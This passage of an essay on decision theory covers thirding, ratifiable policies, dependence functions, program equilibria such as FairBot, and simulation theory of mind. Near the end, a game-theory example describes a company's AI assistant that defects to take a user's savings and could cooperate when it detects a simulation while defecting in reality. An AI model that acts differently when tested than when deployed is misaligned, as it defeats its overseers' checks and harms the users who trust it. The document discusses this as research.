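The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 why thirding suits causal decision theory. Their paper introduced a driver going home at night on a road with two identical exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver can't remember whether they have already passed an exit, so they can't plan to act differently at each one.

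Let p be the probability of driving on at an exit. The plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p², which is largest at p = ⅔. Now suppose the driver follows this plan and reaches an exit. They always reach the first exit and reach the second two-thirds of the time, so a thirder gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. At the first exit, driving on is worth 4 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ = 2 more than turning off. At the second, it is worth 3 less. The causal advantage of driving on is:

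3/5 × 2 − 2/5 × 3 = 0

The driver is indifferent, so they have no reason to abandon the plan. Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if you have no reason to depart from it when you expect to follow it. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best policy to choose in advance is always ratifiable for a causal thirder in problems like this one, where a single agent forgets or has exact copies.

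*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) reaches a similar result for an agent that repeatedly observes something and acts on it, with no memory of earlier steps. UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends the ex ante optimal policy, and SIA is another name for thirding. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent, the result covers the counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem with opaque or transparent boxes.

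The proof starts with a small change to an optimal policy. The change affects expected utility at every point where the agent might be making this choice, in proportion to how often the agent is expected to reach that point. A causal thirder adds up the same effects with the same weights. If the thirder expected to gain by choosing differently, a small change to the policy would improve it, so the policy would not have been optimal.

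The converse is false, because a policy that no small change can improve may still be a bad one. For example, suppose the predictor in the counterfactual mugging asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads. Being someone who pays loses 50 cents on average. Now suppose that after heads the predictor runs two simulations, tells both that the coin landed tails, and gives you the $100 only if both pay. If you expect all the choosers to pay, you will think that a simulated chooser who refused would cost you the $100. A causal thirder has a probability of ⅔ of being one of the simulations, so paying seems to be worth:

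⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33

This chooser pays in every game and loses money in the long run. A causal thirder who expects all the choosers to refuse will refuse, because one simulation gains nothing by paying alone. Both policies are ratifiable, and Taylor compares the difficulty to games where players with a common goal settle on a poor outcome because nobody can improve it alone. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is ratifiable, but it doesn't show that a causal theorist should choose it.

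### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues extend these results from exact copies to people and predictors that resemble you less closely. In their example, the police catch Dorothea and her twin Theodora robbing a bank, and each can cooperate with her sister by staying silent or defect by testifying. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, whatever Theodora does, and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, and she faces the decision on two awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

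Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is 1/6 when Dorothea is sure to defect, ½ when she is evenly divided, and 5/6 when she is sure to cooperate.

Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea, though she runs no simulations. Suppose that on each awakening she simulated Dorothea three times, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. The majority cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora would cooperate with probability 1/6 + ⅔ × (3p² − 2p³), which equals F(p). Dorothea can therefore imagine six simulations of herself, three for each awakening. A thirder would then assign probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being in one of Theodora's simulations.

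A simulated Dorothea affects the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Her cooperation then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that awakening by ⅔. This is worth 3, but only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore:

6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

Dorothea is indifferent when p is about 0.36 or 0.88, so both policies are ratifiable. Always defecting is also ratifiable, because if all the other simulations defect, one cooperative simulation can't change the majority. Ex ante, the policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is about 2.19 at p = 0.88, 2.08 if she always defects, and 1.68 at p = 0.36. The best policy, p = 0.88, is ratifiable, as the theory implies, but so is the worst possible policy, p = 0.36.

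### When no exact simulation will do

Cooper and colleagues call F a dependence function. It takes your policy, the probability that you choose each act, and gives the policy of something else, such as a twin or a predictor. For a perfect simulation in Newcomb's problem, F(p) = p, where p is the probability that you take one box. For the 75% predictor, F(p) = ¼ + ½p.

An exact simulation model exists if you can write the dependence function as

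F(π) = E[g(A₁, …, A_N)]

Here π is your policy, A₁ to A_N are the acts of N simulations that each choose independently according to π, and g is the rule that turns their acts into a response, which can itself be random. Such a model exists exactly when each probability in F(π) is a polynomial in the probabilities of your acts with no negative coefficients. Theodora's function meets this condition despite its minus sign, because the sign disappears when you use both p and 1 − p:

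F(p) = (1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³

A sister with F(p) = 4p(1 − p) does not meet it. She is sure to defect if you are, so she must defect whenever all her simulations do. But she is also sure to cooperate if you toss a fair coin, and all N simulations might then happen to defect, so no finite number of simulations can produce both results.

Another version of Dorothea's problem involves a square root, which also has no exact model. Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random one time in five. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks Theodora will cooperate on both awakenings with that same probability, which means Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Whatever p is, each extra chance of cooperating loses Dorothea 2 and gains her 3, so she should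 want to be someone who always cooperates.

Simulations can approximate any continuous dependence function (one that never jumps) as closely as you like. Theodora could run N simulations on each awakening and replace p under the square root with the share that cooperate. For large enough N, always cooperating is Dorothea's only ratifiable policy. The probability that she is the real Dorothea is 1/(2N + 1), so as N grows and the approximation improves, she becomes more certain that she is a simulation. Each simulation also has less influence, and these two changes cancel out in her decision.

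If the function is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere, the model doesn't need an ever-growing number of simulations. A causal theorist only asks whether to depart from the policy they expect to follow, so the model only has to be accurate for small departures from it. If Dorothea expects to cooperate, one simulation per awakening is enough, and her probability of being herself is then ⅓.

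The most general method, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding, doesn't use simulations. It describes how something responds to a small change in your policy with a weight ρ and a transformation τ. If you move a small fraction ε of the way from policy π to policy π′, then:

F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ε × ρ × (τ(π′) − F(π))

So F moves towards τ(π′) ρ times as fast as you move towards π′. Your credence that you are at a given point in the problem is proportional to that point's expected frequency times the weight of whatever acts there. If you are the predictor's forecast and choose an act, you treat the forecast as following the policy that τ assigns to that act.

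Many weights are possible. If the forecast by the 75% predictor has a weight of 1, you have an even chance of being the forecast, and taking one box in the forecast gives the box a 75% chance of being full. If it has a weight of 9, you are 90% sure that you are the forecast, but your choice in the forecast changes the chance of a full box by only 1/18. One-boxing is then better by 0.9 × 1/18 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $49,900. This is a tenth of the ex ante gain of $499,000, because the weights of the forecast and the real choice now add up to 10.

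The main theorem says that if F is differentiable, a policy is ratifiable for a causal theorist with these credences exactly when

∂E[u | π]/∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a

In words, shifting the policy slightly towards any act doesn't raise its ex ante expected utility, to first order. The best policy always satisfies this condition, but worse policies may too, as they may with exact copies.

### Poisoned wine

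The theorem doesn't extend to predictors whose response jumps. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that you will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. You should want to be someone who never drinks, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of drinking would make the predictor poison the wine.

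Suppose you expect never to drink. The wine is then safe, and drinking it would make you better off if you are the real chooser. If you are the prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real you won't drink whether or not the wine is safe. So drinking seems better as long as you give any credence to being real, which means that never drinking is not ratifiable.

The proof rules out every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The first is that you give some credence to being any exact copy of you that might exist, and treat your choice as making a difference to what that copy does. The second is that you give no credence to being in a situation that can't arise. You could avoid the result by rejecting the second condition and believing that you might be looking at poisoned wine, even though someone who never drinks will never see any.

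A predictor that ran simulations couldn't behave quite like this. If it ran N simulations and poisoned the wine when any of them drank, someone who drank only rarely would often escape detection. The best policy would be to drink with a probability of about 1/(202N), or about one in 200,000 for a thousand simulations. A causal thirder could accept this policy. The impossible case requires a predictor that can distinguish a tiny probability from zero, perhaps by examining how you make decisions.

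The positive results also require the real and simulated choosers to randomise independently. Suppose you can pay $1 for one of two boxes. The predictor puts $3 in whichever box your simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if the simulation buys neither. If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, you can buy a box at random and gain 50 cents on average. If the simulation's coin always lands the same way as yours, any box you buy will be empty, and the best policy is to buy neither. But if you expect to buy neither, each box has an even chance of containing $3, so buying one seems to be worth 50 cents. This reason to buy remains however you divide your credence between being the real chooser and being the simulated one. The problem arises for a deterministic automaton with a perfect simulation, because any coin the automaton tosses lands the same way in the simulation.

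### One simulation for a million choosers

A predictor can base many predictions on one simulation. Suppose a million exact copies of you each face their own pair of boxes, and the predictor has run one simulation to decide how to fill them all. There are 1,000,001 choosers, so your chance of being the simulation is less than one in a million. A causal theorist who would take one box only if that chance were above 1 in 1,001 might seem bound to take both.

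But that threshold assumes that the simulation fills one box. Here a simulation that takes one box puts a million dollars in each of a million boxes, or $1,000,000,000,000 in all. If you care equally about all the copies, the causal advantage of one-boxing is:

(1/1,000,001) × $1,000,000,000,000 − (1,000,000/1,000,001) × $1,000 ≈ $998,999

You have only a small chance of being the simulation, but the simulation controls enough to make up for that. Multiplying by the number of choosers gives $999,000 for each of the million real choosers, the same gain as when a perfect predictor simulates one person.

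The result changes if the simulated chooser cares about only one of the copies. Its choice is then worth only $1,000,000 to it, which adds about $1 to the expected value of one-boxing, while the chance that you are real subtracts about $1,000, so taking both boxes is better. One-boxing is better only if the simulation would care about more than 1,000 of the copies, or would value each dollar a copy receives at more than a tenth of a cent of its own.

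Caring about so many copies is more demanding than caring about one person who will carry on your life. That extra demand disappears if the million choosers are all the same person. For example, the predictor could offer you the boxes every day, put all the money into the same bank account, and erase your memory each night. A simulation that cared about your bank balance would then have reason to take one box, even if it cared about nobody else.

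### What counts as a copy

All these calculations assume that you know which things in the world you might be. One participant in *Omega lies* objected that causal decision theory needs a "finding copies of me in the world" module, and that it is unclear how to design one. The participant asked why a simulation should count as a copy if a prediction does not, and how the module would treat imprecise or encrypted simulations. A computer could in principle run a model of you that nobody could recognise without the key.

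The participant preferred updateless decision theory, which uses how strongly each thing is logically correlated with your decision and doesn't have to sort things into copies and non-copies. Someone objected that this also needs a module that nobody has built. The participant answered that every agent needs some way of handling uncertainty about mathematics, for example when deciding whether to spend time looking for a fast solution to a hard problem, and that causal decision theory would need a way of finding copies in addition.

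Cooper and colleagues avoid the need for a copy-finder by starting from the dependence function. They count anything whose behaviour varies with your policy, as far as you can tell, as something you might be. They include things that don't closely resemble you so that twins who differ in irrelevant ways can still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose you wear red shoes and your twin wears blue ones. If you look down, you know which twin you are, and an ordinary causal theorist will defect even though the shoes have nothing to do with how either twin decides. Cooper and colleagues' theory lets you give some credence to being the twin in blue shoes while you are looking at red ones.

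They suggest that this can be justified if identifying with something should depend only on its "behavioural or functional properties". Oesterheld had similarly proposed, in a comment on Taylor's post, identifying with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with you. But a lookup table can match your behaviour without having the organisation that functionalists care about, so functionalism supports identifying with a detailed simulation but not with every accurate forecast.

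The freedom to choose weights is another reason to doubt that these credences are beliefs about who you are. With the 75% predictor, you can be 50% or 90% sure that you are the forecast, and nothing you could learn about the predictor would show which is right. Even with real simulations, the credence can change without affecting the decision. If the predictor runs an extra simulation and ignores it, a thirder who wants to know where they are still has to count it, because it might be conscious. When a forecast involves no simulation, the credence seems to be only a way of keeping track of how strongly the forecast responds to your policy.

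The theory's definition of what can depend on you is also very broad. It covers anything for which your policy is evidence, even if that thing isn't a model of you and doesn't share your decision procedure. In Neal's version of the smoking lesion, where the lesion affects which decision theory people find convincing, your policy is evidence about whether you have it. The definition doesn't exclude the lesion, so you could give some credence to being the lesion and refuse to smoke to prevent it. An evidential theorist may welcome the refusal, and Cooper and colleagues define the ex ante optimal policy in evidential terms. A causal theorist like Neal would still smoke, and would want a better reason than matching behaviour to believe that they might be a lesion.

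## Programs that predict each other by running or reading code

If the chooser is a computer program, a predictor can copy the code of its decision procedure and run it, or read the code and work out the result without running anything. The difference between simulating a program and reasoning about it is usually clear, because the instructions either ran or didn't, though the same line is hard to draw with people. Game theorists have studied programs that predict each other in both ways, mostly in the prisoner's dilemma.

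### Submitting a program instead of a choice

Suppose you and a stranger can each take $1 for yourselves (defect) or have a sponsor give the other person $3 (cooperate). The table shows what you receive.

| | The stranger cooperates | The stranger defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| You defect | $4 | $1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if you both care only about your own money, you will both defect and get $1 each.

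Suppose that each of you submits a program to play for you, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although others had studied such games in the 1980s. The standard example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If you submit CliqueBot, the stranger gets $3 by submitting it too and at most $1 by submitting anything else.

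Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can also support any outcome that independent choices could produce, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others were trying to punish them. In the game above, that minimum is $1. So in one equilibrium, you always cooperate and the stranger cooperates only 60% of the time. You average $1.80 and the stranger averages $3.40. If you submit any other program, the stranger's program defects.

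CliqueBot defects against any program that isn't an exact copy of itself, so it treats every character in the code, even a space, as relevant to the choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment is enough to end cooperation, even though comments have no effect on what a program does.

Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, recalls an early tournament where programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

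### Two programs that run each other

You could ignore the text and submit a program that runs the stranger's program, with your own code as its input, and copies the move it makes. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. It fails if the stranger has the same idea:

1. Your program starts the stranger's program to find out its move.
2. The stranger's program starts a copy of yours to find out your move.
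3. That copy starts another copy of the stranger's program, and so on.

When programs simulate each other before choosing a move, none of them ever moves, because each simulation needs the result of another simulation inside it. The usual Newcomb predictor avoids this problem because the chooser doesn't simulate the predictor.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves it with a small change. With a small probability e, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and copies its move. If both players submit this program, every run has some chance of ending the regress, so the regress eventually ends. With e at 0.05, the chance of at least one simulation is 0.95, the chance of at least two is 0.95², and so on. The expected number of nested simulations is therefore:

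0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/0.05 = 19

Half the time there are no more than 13 simulations, but about once in 170 games there are at least 100. The innermost program cooperates outright and each program outside it copies that move, so both players always cooperate. The size of e affects only how long they take.

The stranger can't do better by submitting something less cooperative. Suppose the stranger's program cooperates with probability p when it receives your code. Your program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, and the stranger's average winnings are:

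3 × (0.05 + 0.95p) + (1 − p) = 1.15 + 1.85p

The stranger wins the most, $3, when p = 1. A program that always defects wins only $1.15. The stranger would like to cooperate in your simulation and defect in reality, but the program receives the same input in both cases and can't tell them apart.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. His program does something similar in a game played only once, with each nested simulation serving as an earlier round.

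These programs are too simple to have beliefs about where they are, but a more sophisticated program in the same position might. Your program runs 20 times on average, once for real and 19 times inside a simulation, so a thirder would give only a 5% probability to being the real run. About 9.7 of the 20 runs help to determine the stranger's move, because they belong to the chain that starts with the stranger's real program. The other 10.3 help to determine yours. If every other run cooperates, defecting loses you $3 in the first chain and gains you $1 in the second. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore:

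(9.74 × $3 − 10.26 × $1)/20 ≈ $0.95

A causal thirder who cares about your winnings would cooperate.

Filan objects that running the same two programs back and forth is wasteful. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, could avoid most of the work. It could detect that each level only copies the next one and replace the regress with the instruction to cooperate. The same source code could then produce 19 simulations on one machine and none on another. If the programs were complex enough to be conscious, the choice of compiler would change the number of conscious choosers but not what any player did.

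### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, a program that, instead of running its opponent, searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. They avoid the trouble that two programs have when they simulate each other, even though what each FairBot does depends on what it can prove about the other.

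The theorem applies to formal proof systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. A consistent system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. For example, it can't prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because it could then also prove that 0 = 1.

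Suppose two players submit FairBots that they wrote separately. Let A be the statement that your FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the stranger's does. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof of A, the stranger's FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If there is a proof of B, your FairBot finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of each, so it would make "A and B" true.
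4. All of this follows from the two programs' code, so the system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof of cooperation exists, so two FairBots cooperate. Without the theorem, mutual defection would seem just as consistent, since two FairBots that found no proof would both defect. If you swapped the two moves in the code, the same theorem would lead to mutual defection, because each program would search for a proof that the other defects and find it. Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, where you have to choose a good one.

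A real program can't search through proofs forever. The 2016 paper proves a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches, and two FairBots with different limits can still cooperate if both limits are high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the unbounded argument to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

The proof uses only one fact about the opponent's code, that the opponent cooperates if it finds a proof that FairBot does. It doesn't trace the opponent's search for that proof. A chooser facing a predictor that relied on such a proof would have no reason to think it was itself a simulation. A follower of causal decision theory would therefore defect, FairBot would find no proof of cooperation, and both would get $1. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because FairBot's move depends on the chooser's decision procedure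 even though FairBot never runs it.

Proofs have a practical disadvantage. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, though we can still run one.

Players don't have to agree on a method in advance. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers whether programs of different designs cooperate. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a simpler proof-based program, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove when the opponent is his own program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does his.

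### An opponent that always cooperates

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which costs FairBot's owner $1. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition requires a stronger proof system. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to rule out a false proof that the program cooperates, and a consistent system of this kind can't prove that it has no such false proofs.

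| Your program | Against a copy with an extra space | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Oesterheld isn't sure that cooperating with a constant cooperator is a mistake, because whoever wrote it may have had a reason. Suppose the stranger tosses a coin and submits a program that always cooperates if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they submit one that runs your program against the heads program and copies your program's move. When your program receives the heads program's code, it may be in the real game, or the tails program may be running it. Defecting gains you $1 if the coin landed heads and loses you $3 if it landed tails,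 so cooperating earns you $1 more on average than defecting (½ × $3 − ½ × $1).

This version of the argument that you might be the simulation doesn't depend on consciousness, because your program's move inside the tails program can affect your winnings even if your program experiences nothing. The argument does depend on someone having a reason to run your program. Oesterheld gives the example of a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Probably nobody is simulating how you treat the rock, so you can defect against it. Filan worries that a program would then have to identify which things around it are agents, and Oesterheld accepts that it has to form beliefs about this.

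### A chooser that can work out the forecast

A predictor that reasons about code can forecast a chooser with much more computing power than its own. Decision theorists discuss this in a problem called "agent simulates predictor". Suppose that a Newcomb predictor has the chooser's code but can carry out only a million steps of reasoning. It fills the opaque box if it can prove within that limit that the chooser will take one box. The chooser has the predictor's code and can carry out a trillion steps. It could reason as follows:

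1. It runs the predictor's entire calculation and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. Taking both boxes wins $1,000 more either way.
3. It therefore takes both boxes.

The predictor can't run the chooser, but it can tell from the code that the chooser will take both boxes whatever the forecast is. So it leaves the opaque box empty, and the chooser gets $1,000. A simpler program that takes one box without calculating anything gets $1,000,000.

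Aaronson says that predicting an agent takes slightly more computing power than the agent uses, which is true if the predictor has to run the agent. This predictor is accurate with a millionth as much, because the trillion steps don't affect the choice. The chooser can be sure that it is real, since the predictor had no time to simulate it. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, and so does evidential decision theory, because a chooser that has calculated the forecast learns nothing more about it by choosing.

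A follower of functional decision theory has a harder problem. The theory recommends taking one box even when both are transparent, and knowing the forecast is much like seeing into the box. But to follow that advice here, the chooser has to suppose that a calculation it has already completed had a different result.

The chooser could avoid the loss by deciding how to respond to the forecast before working it out. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that a predictor who tells you its forecast can influence what you do by choosing among the forecasts you would make true. But you decide how you would respond to each forecast, and you can decide to take only one box whatever you learn, as with transparent boxes. It is hard to know when to make this decision because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, real agents think of new possibilities as they go along, so an earlier self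 doesn't know enough to settle everything in advance. They list this among the open problems of decision theory.

Reasoning about your own code can go wrong even when there is no other player. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so brings more money, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10 and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and by Löb's theorem this means P has a proof. Given enough time to search,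 the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate thus leads this agent to choose the smaller sum. The proof is correct, and so is the agent's prediction of its own choice. The agent's mistake is to treat a logical "if" as information about what would happen if it took the $10. FairBot avoids this mistake because it only needs to know what its opponent does, not what would happen if the opponent did something else.

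### Three pirates and a lawyer

Oesterheld's fix doesn't work well with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average. At the tenth level, the expected number of new runs is 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, and the process may never end.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving each program a sequence of random numbers. The program uses the sequence to set how many imaginary earlier rounds of the game to simulate. It then simulates all the programs in each of those rounds, giving them shortened versions of the sequence so that they simulate fewer rounds. A program in the first round moves without simulating any others. The programs can also store results to avoid repeating simulations. A simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after its own, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

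If all the programs receive the same random numbers, they can support any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. If each program has its own random numbers, they can't support some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 pieces of gold. If all the pirates cooperate, they get ten each. A pirate can defect and take 14, which leaves a cooperator with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two of them do, everyone gets nine.

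Two pirates could deter the third from defecting by both hiring lawyers, but they have to know when to do it. Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects three-quarters of the time, using a random number that stays the same throughout each opponent's simulations. Each of the other programs simulates this pirate with its own random numbers, so the simulated pirate defects three-quarters of the time, regardless of what the real pirate does or what happens in the other program's simulations. If the two programs respond to a simulated defection by hiring lawyers, they often fail to do so together, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting, he averages about 10.66. Both averages are above ten, so these programs can't keep all three pirates cooperating.

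CliqueBot's method of comparing texts would work here, because the program would detect that the first pirate had submitted something different and could hire a lawyer every time. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. A program's text shows how often it will defect, which can't be determined by running it with one set of random numbers.

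### Paying to simulate

This section has so far treated simulation as free. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) treat it as a move that one player can buy. In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 from her, including all her savings. If she walks out, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Alice walks out, because Bobble would gain more by making the assistant defect.

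Now suppose Bobble shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. If she does, she trusts the assistant only if it cooperates in the simulation. This doesn't make Bobble completely honest. If the assistant always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, which would make defection profitable again. In equilibrium, Alice simulates just often enough to leave Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble defects just often enough to leave her indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly.

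Let d be the probability that the assistant defects. In thousands of dollars, trusting blindly is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d to Alice, and simulating is worth 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when 100d = 7, so the assistant defects 7% of the time. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Cooperating always brings Bobble 25, while defecting brings 150(1 − s), because it succeeds only if Alice trusts blindly. These are equal when s = 5/6, so Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant blindly. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

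If the price of simulating falls to $1,000, the assistant defects only 1% of the time and Alice gains $23,750. She still simulates five times in six, because her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent and the price she pays doesn't affect Bobble's winnings. At the original price of $7,000, there is also a worse equilibrium in which Bobble makes the assistant defect at least 72% of the time. Even simulating isn't worth the price then, so Alice walks out.

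The main theorem about cooperation covers games where lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to a move first. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, leaving aside certain ties, if simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount, there is always an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than every equilibrium without it.

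Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose you and a partner could start a business that would earn you 100 each, and your partner would keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess would send you to jail, so you wouldn't try to steal the money. But if you could easily simulate your partner choosing a password, you would learn it and steal the money. Your partner would expect this and refuse to start the business, so neither of you would earn the 100.

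Newcomb's problem resembles the trust game, with the chooser in Bobble's position. But the Newcomb predictor always makes a prediction and always responds to it in the same way, while Alice has her own interests and sometimes doesn't bother to simulate. If she always simulated, the choice would be easy, because Bobble would get $25,000 by making the assistant cooperate and nothing by making it defect.

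Alice also relies on the assistant being unable to tell when it is in a simulation. If it could tell, Bobble could make it cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality, and Alice would lose her savings as well as the $7,000. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this may become harder to prevent as AI agents become more capable. Bobble could also show Alice one program and use another.

### Participants that someone can copy exactly

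Neal limits the standard version of Newcomb's problem to human participants and considers AIs on digital computers separately. Someone could duplicate an AI exactly, and Neal thinks the right choice for it may differ from a human's. The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent copying a file, and the AI has no stray memories that the copy lacks.

Exact copying can include the participant's random choices. Most programs calculate their random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so copying the seed also copies every later random choice. An AI with a copied seed would always choose the same as its simulations, so it couldn't earn the extra eight cents that randomising brings in Neal's case of three simulations. To earn them, it would need a source of randomness that the predictor couldn't copy, such as a Geiger counter next to a radioactive sample.

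## People who predict others by using their own decision-making

Your mind works in much the same way as a friend's, so although you can't copy your friend's mind, you may be able to use your own as the model. To guess a chess opponent's next move, for example, you can imagine playing their side and see what you would do. Simulation theory is the view that we usually understand other people in this way. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the modern version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its most influential defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997). People, unlike Newcomb's predictor, can be studied in experiments, and psychologists have run some to see how people predict each other.

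### Making a decision without acting on it

Suppose Frank is standing outside a café and you want to know whether he will go in. According to simulation theory, you could work it out as follows:

1. You pretend to want a beer, as Frank does, and to believe that this café sells it.
2. You feed the pretended wish and belief into the system you use for your own decisions.
3. The system produces a decision to go in.
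4. You keep that decision from moving your legs, and take it as your forecast of what Frank will do.

Philosophers call this running the decision system off-line. It is a kind of partial simulation, but it runs your own decision procedure on Frank's inputs. You can do this without knowing how people make decisions, just as you can test a model aircraft in a wind tunnel without knowing aerodynamics.

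The main rival, called the theory-theory, holds that we predict people by applying generalisations about minds, most of which we couldn't state. One might be that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. You can then infer, without imagining anything, that Frank will go in. Some defenders think children work out these generalisations from evidence, as scientists do, and others think many are innate.

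The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that the two views were really different. If you pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what you imagine depends entirely on what you know about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should differ. Heal and Goldman answered that your mind works like other people's but not like a bridge, so you can use it to predict people without the theory you would need to predict a bridge. If they are right, the method works only to the extent that you and the other person are alike.

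Heal restricts simulation to thoughts that follow rationally from other thoughts. If you know that a friend wants sushi and believes she can order it by phone, you can simulate her decision to call. But to predict how a drug will affect her state of mind, you have to know what the drug does, because she doesn't reason her way into that state.

You could also take the drug yourself. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, distinguish this from pretending, because you are really in the other person's situation. Similarly, you can predict what someone will get when they add 123, 456 and 789 by doing the sum yourself. They accept that people sometimes predict each other this way, but doubt that we can do the same with beliefs and wishes we only pretend to have.

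### A ticket you chose yourself

Stich and Nichols proposed testing simulation theory on choices that most people would find surprising. If people predict others by using their own decision system, their predictions should reproduce that system's oddities, including ones they have never heard of, whereas predictions based on information about minds will be wrong wherever that information is incomplete or mistaken.

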